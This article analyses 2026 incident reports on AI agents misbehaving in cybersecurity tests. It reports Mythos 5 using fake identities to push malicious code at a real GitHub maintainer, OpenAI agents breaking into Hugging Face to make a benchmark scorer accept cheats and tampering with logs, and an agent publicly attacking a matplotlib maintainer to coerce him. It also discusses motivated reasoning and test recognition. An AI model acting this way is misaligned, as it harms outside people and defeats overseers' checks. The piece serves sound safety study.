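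The overall rate was 8% (10 of 122 runs), but none of the models had that rate. It was 21% for Mythos 5, 3% for Sol and zero for the other five. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the Mythos 5 figure, reporting nine runs in 43. The zeros are weak evidence that the other five models are less prone to such actions than Mythos 5, because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model as prone to them as Mythos 5 would complete nine runs without one about 12% of the time.

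Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, so they were not 19 separate incidents. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the internet that later agents found and used. An ordinary margin of error would therefore make the rates look more precise than they are.

The headline of Moon (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*, gave the two companies equal prominence, although one Anthropic model took 17 of the 19 actions. *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* (Liu and Gold, 2026) reported the internet access and lowered safeguards but referred to "122 cybersecurity challenges". AISI had made 122 attempts at two challenges, according to the technical report that Willison quotes in *Incident Report*. Ten bad runs across 122 different challenges would have been much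 broader evidence about how these models behave.

In its first response, Anthropic stressed that AISI had tested the models under "deliberately permissive conditions". AISI had used the same phrase and accepted that its choices partly enabled the behaviour. A mistake in some prompts had also made the task look impossible to solve within its intended scope. But in some runs, the agent went beyond that scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly, so the conditions don't fully explain the behaviour.

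### Five rates for one model

UK AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis on 23 October. AISI's post, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), accompanies a detailed paper by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The researchers restarted the worst run from a summary of the agent's earlier work and simulated everything that happened next. They could edit the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They also built 100 new simulated scenarios.

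The results for Mythos 5 vary greatly with the starting point. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the 83% figure comes from Anthropic's own replays.

| Where the runs started | What counted | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The beginning of the original test | Any unsanctioned action | 21% |
| New simulated scenarios, after earlier attempts had failed | Trying to deliver malicious code | 60% |
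| One point in the original record | Starting the attack on the GitHub project | 83% |
| Just before the agent submitted the malicious code, with 16 edits to the summary | Continuing the attack | 100% |
| The same point, with the edits and a section that prohibited attacking | Continuing the attack | 12% (3 of 25) |

All five figures are correct, but none is the rate at which Mythos 5 attacks people. The last two rows also show that the model could be stopped. An explicit prohibition stopped it in 22 of 25 runs, although evidence that the maintainer was real didn't. Järviniemi and colleagues are still concerned about the other three runs, which is reasonable.

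Such behaviour looks extremely rare when the denominator is every transcript searched. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million of the company's own transcripts, carried out after some separate incidents. Anthropic found four cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems, or one in 120 million transcripts. But an agent without internet access can't break into an outside system, and the first scan, which looked for signs of internet access, passed on only 9.2 million transcripts for closer review.

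### Did the model know?

Järviniemi and colleagues also started separate runs from the same summary. In some they asked Mythos 5 directly whether attacking would harm a real person, and in others they let it continue the task. It often answered yes in situations where, in the other runs, it went on attacking. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reported that the model agreed the attack would be harmful "and subsequently proceeded with the attack regardless", but the answers and the attacks came from different runs.

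This is evidence of inconsistency, and Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. The newspaper described a model that weighed the harm and went ahead. That may fit some runs, since possible harm came up in the reasoning text in 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model.

Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was simulated. In one justification, it reasoned that the maintainer was probably an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid justification, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" because the errors always favoured carrying on with the task and because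 less capable Anthropic models made fewer of them.

A model could also make errors in this direction by relying too heavily on the expectation that targets in cybersecurity exercises are simulated, as they usually are. Researchers could distinguish this from motivated reasoning with a task that the model could complete only if the target were real. Motivated reasoning predicts that the model would then mistake simulated targets for real ones. Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on, without new evidence, which somewhat favours motivated reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about causes is indirect and that they rely heavily on reasoning text, which may not show what produced the behaviour.

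### Better training or better recognition of tests

In the 100 simulated scenarios, Anthropic's newer models behaved far better than Mythos 5. Opus 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents Anthropic and AISI as disagreeing about why. Anthropic suggests improved alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised they were being tested.

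These positions are compatible. "May have contributed" doesn't exclude recognition, and AISI doesn't claim that training had no effect. The question is how much of the improvement each explains. If s is the share of runs in which a model suspects an alignment test, then

observed attack rate = s × (rate when it suspects) + (1 − s) × (rate when it doesn't)

Mythos 5 mentioned suspecting a test in only 2% of its runs, so its 60% attack rate is close to its rate when it suspects nothing. Suppose that Opus 5 would attack at the same rate when it suspected nothing and would never attack when it suspected a test. Its overall rate would then be 1% only if it suspected a test in about 98% of runs. If it suspected one less often, something besides suspicion must also have lowered the rate.

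Järviniemi and colleagues report much more suspicion of being tested in the newer Anthropic models, but a count of written suspicions can't show how often models recognise a test, because they may do so without writing it down. Tasks that models can't distinguish from real work would give better evidence. A different Anthropic assessment, reported in eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs of Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Both assessments found an improvement, but a reader who had seen only AISI's 0.3% figure would have thought the problem almost solved.

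Models can also have the same rate for different reasons. Neither OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code. The main reason in GPT-5.5's reasoning text was that an attack faced practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. If these were the real reasons, an easier target could raise GPT-5.5's rate above zero without changing Opus 5.5's.

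AISI set up the test and Anthropic trained the model, so both organisations have a stake in the answer. They shared findings and then wrote separate analyses, although Kumari calls their work a "joint review". Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence than one report but weaker than two fully independent ones. METR is also due to review the transcripts.

### What the Hugging Face agents were after

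Also in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had run the agents with reduced safeguards. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark. Commentators repeated this explanation; thezvi wrote in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that a model had hacked the company "to get the answers".

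METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research then spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

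The order of events supports the view that the agents kept working because they didn't know whether the scorer would accept their cheat. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that the agents had a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs. Agents that needed only answers would have had little reason to continue once they had a cheat for every problem.

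The two explanations call for different precautions, because moving the answers out of reach would remove the reason for the attack under the first but not under the second. Neither excuses the agents, who were still trying to get credit for work they hadn't done. A reader who took "understanding the scorer" to mean harmless curiosity would miss this.

The revised explanation is also uncertain. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and about 700 took part in the attack, so a single motive can at best describe what most of them were doing. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. OpenAI could get firmer evidence by rerunning the evaluation in a sealed copy of the environment, giving some agents a full description of the scorer, and seeing whether they still tried to reach outside systems.

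Early readers who repeated OpenAI's first explanation had understood it correctly, but they were too quick to assume that the motive it gave was as well established as the break-in.

### When one case is enough

AISI wrote in August that it couldn't yet say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere, but that the behaviour warranted attention because it was "possible, sustained, and new". A behaviour report is worth taking seriously even without a rate, because one clear case refutes the claim that a model never does something.

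The attack with fake identities happened in one of Mythos 5's 43 runs. If we treat the runs as independent, the 95% confidence interval for its frequency under those conditions is about 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 8. That range is too wide for a forecast, but even 1 in 1,700 would be unacceptable for an agent that a company ran thousands of times a day under similar conditions.

People also often dismiss these reports because the behaviour occurred "only in a test". This is a fair objection to applying the 84% or the 60% to ordinary use, but it doesn't show that the rate there is zero. The phrase also hides an important difference between the cases, because the engineer in the Opus 4 scenario was fictional and the maintainer in AISI's test was a real person.

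Järviniemi and colleagues point out that even in deployment, some models write that they are in a simulation. They therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has written that nothing around it is real.

An agent has also used coercion outside a test. Anthropic describes a case in which a human maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected an agent's proposed change, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The case is evidence against the idea that agents pressure people only in scenarios designed to make them do so, though one case isn't enough to estimate how often it happens.

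AISI changed its own tests without waiting for a reliable rate. Its evaluators must now justify internet access, which used to be standard in its cyber testing, and it is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. Those precautions make sense whether the true rate is nearer 1 in 8 or 1 in 1,700.
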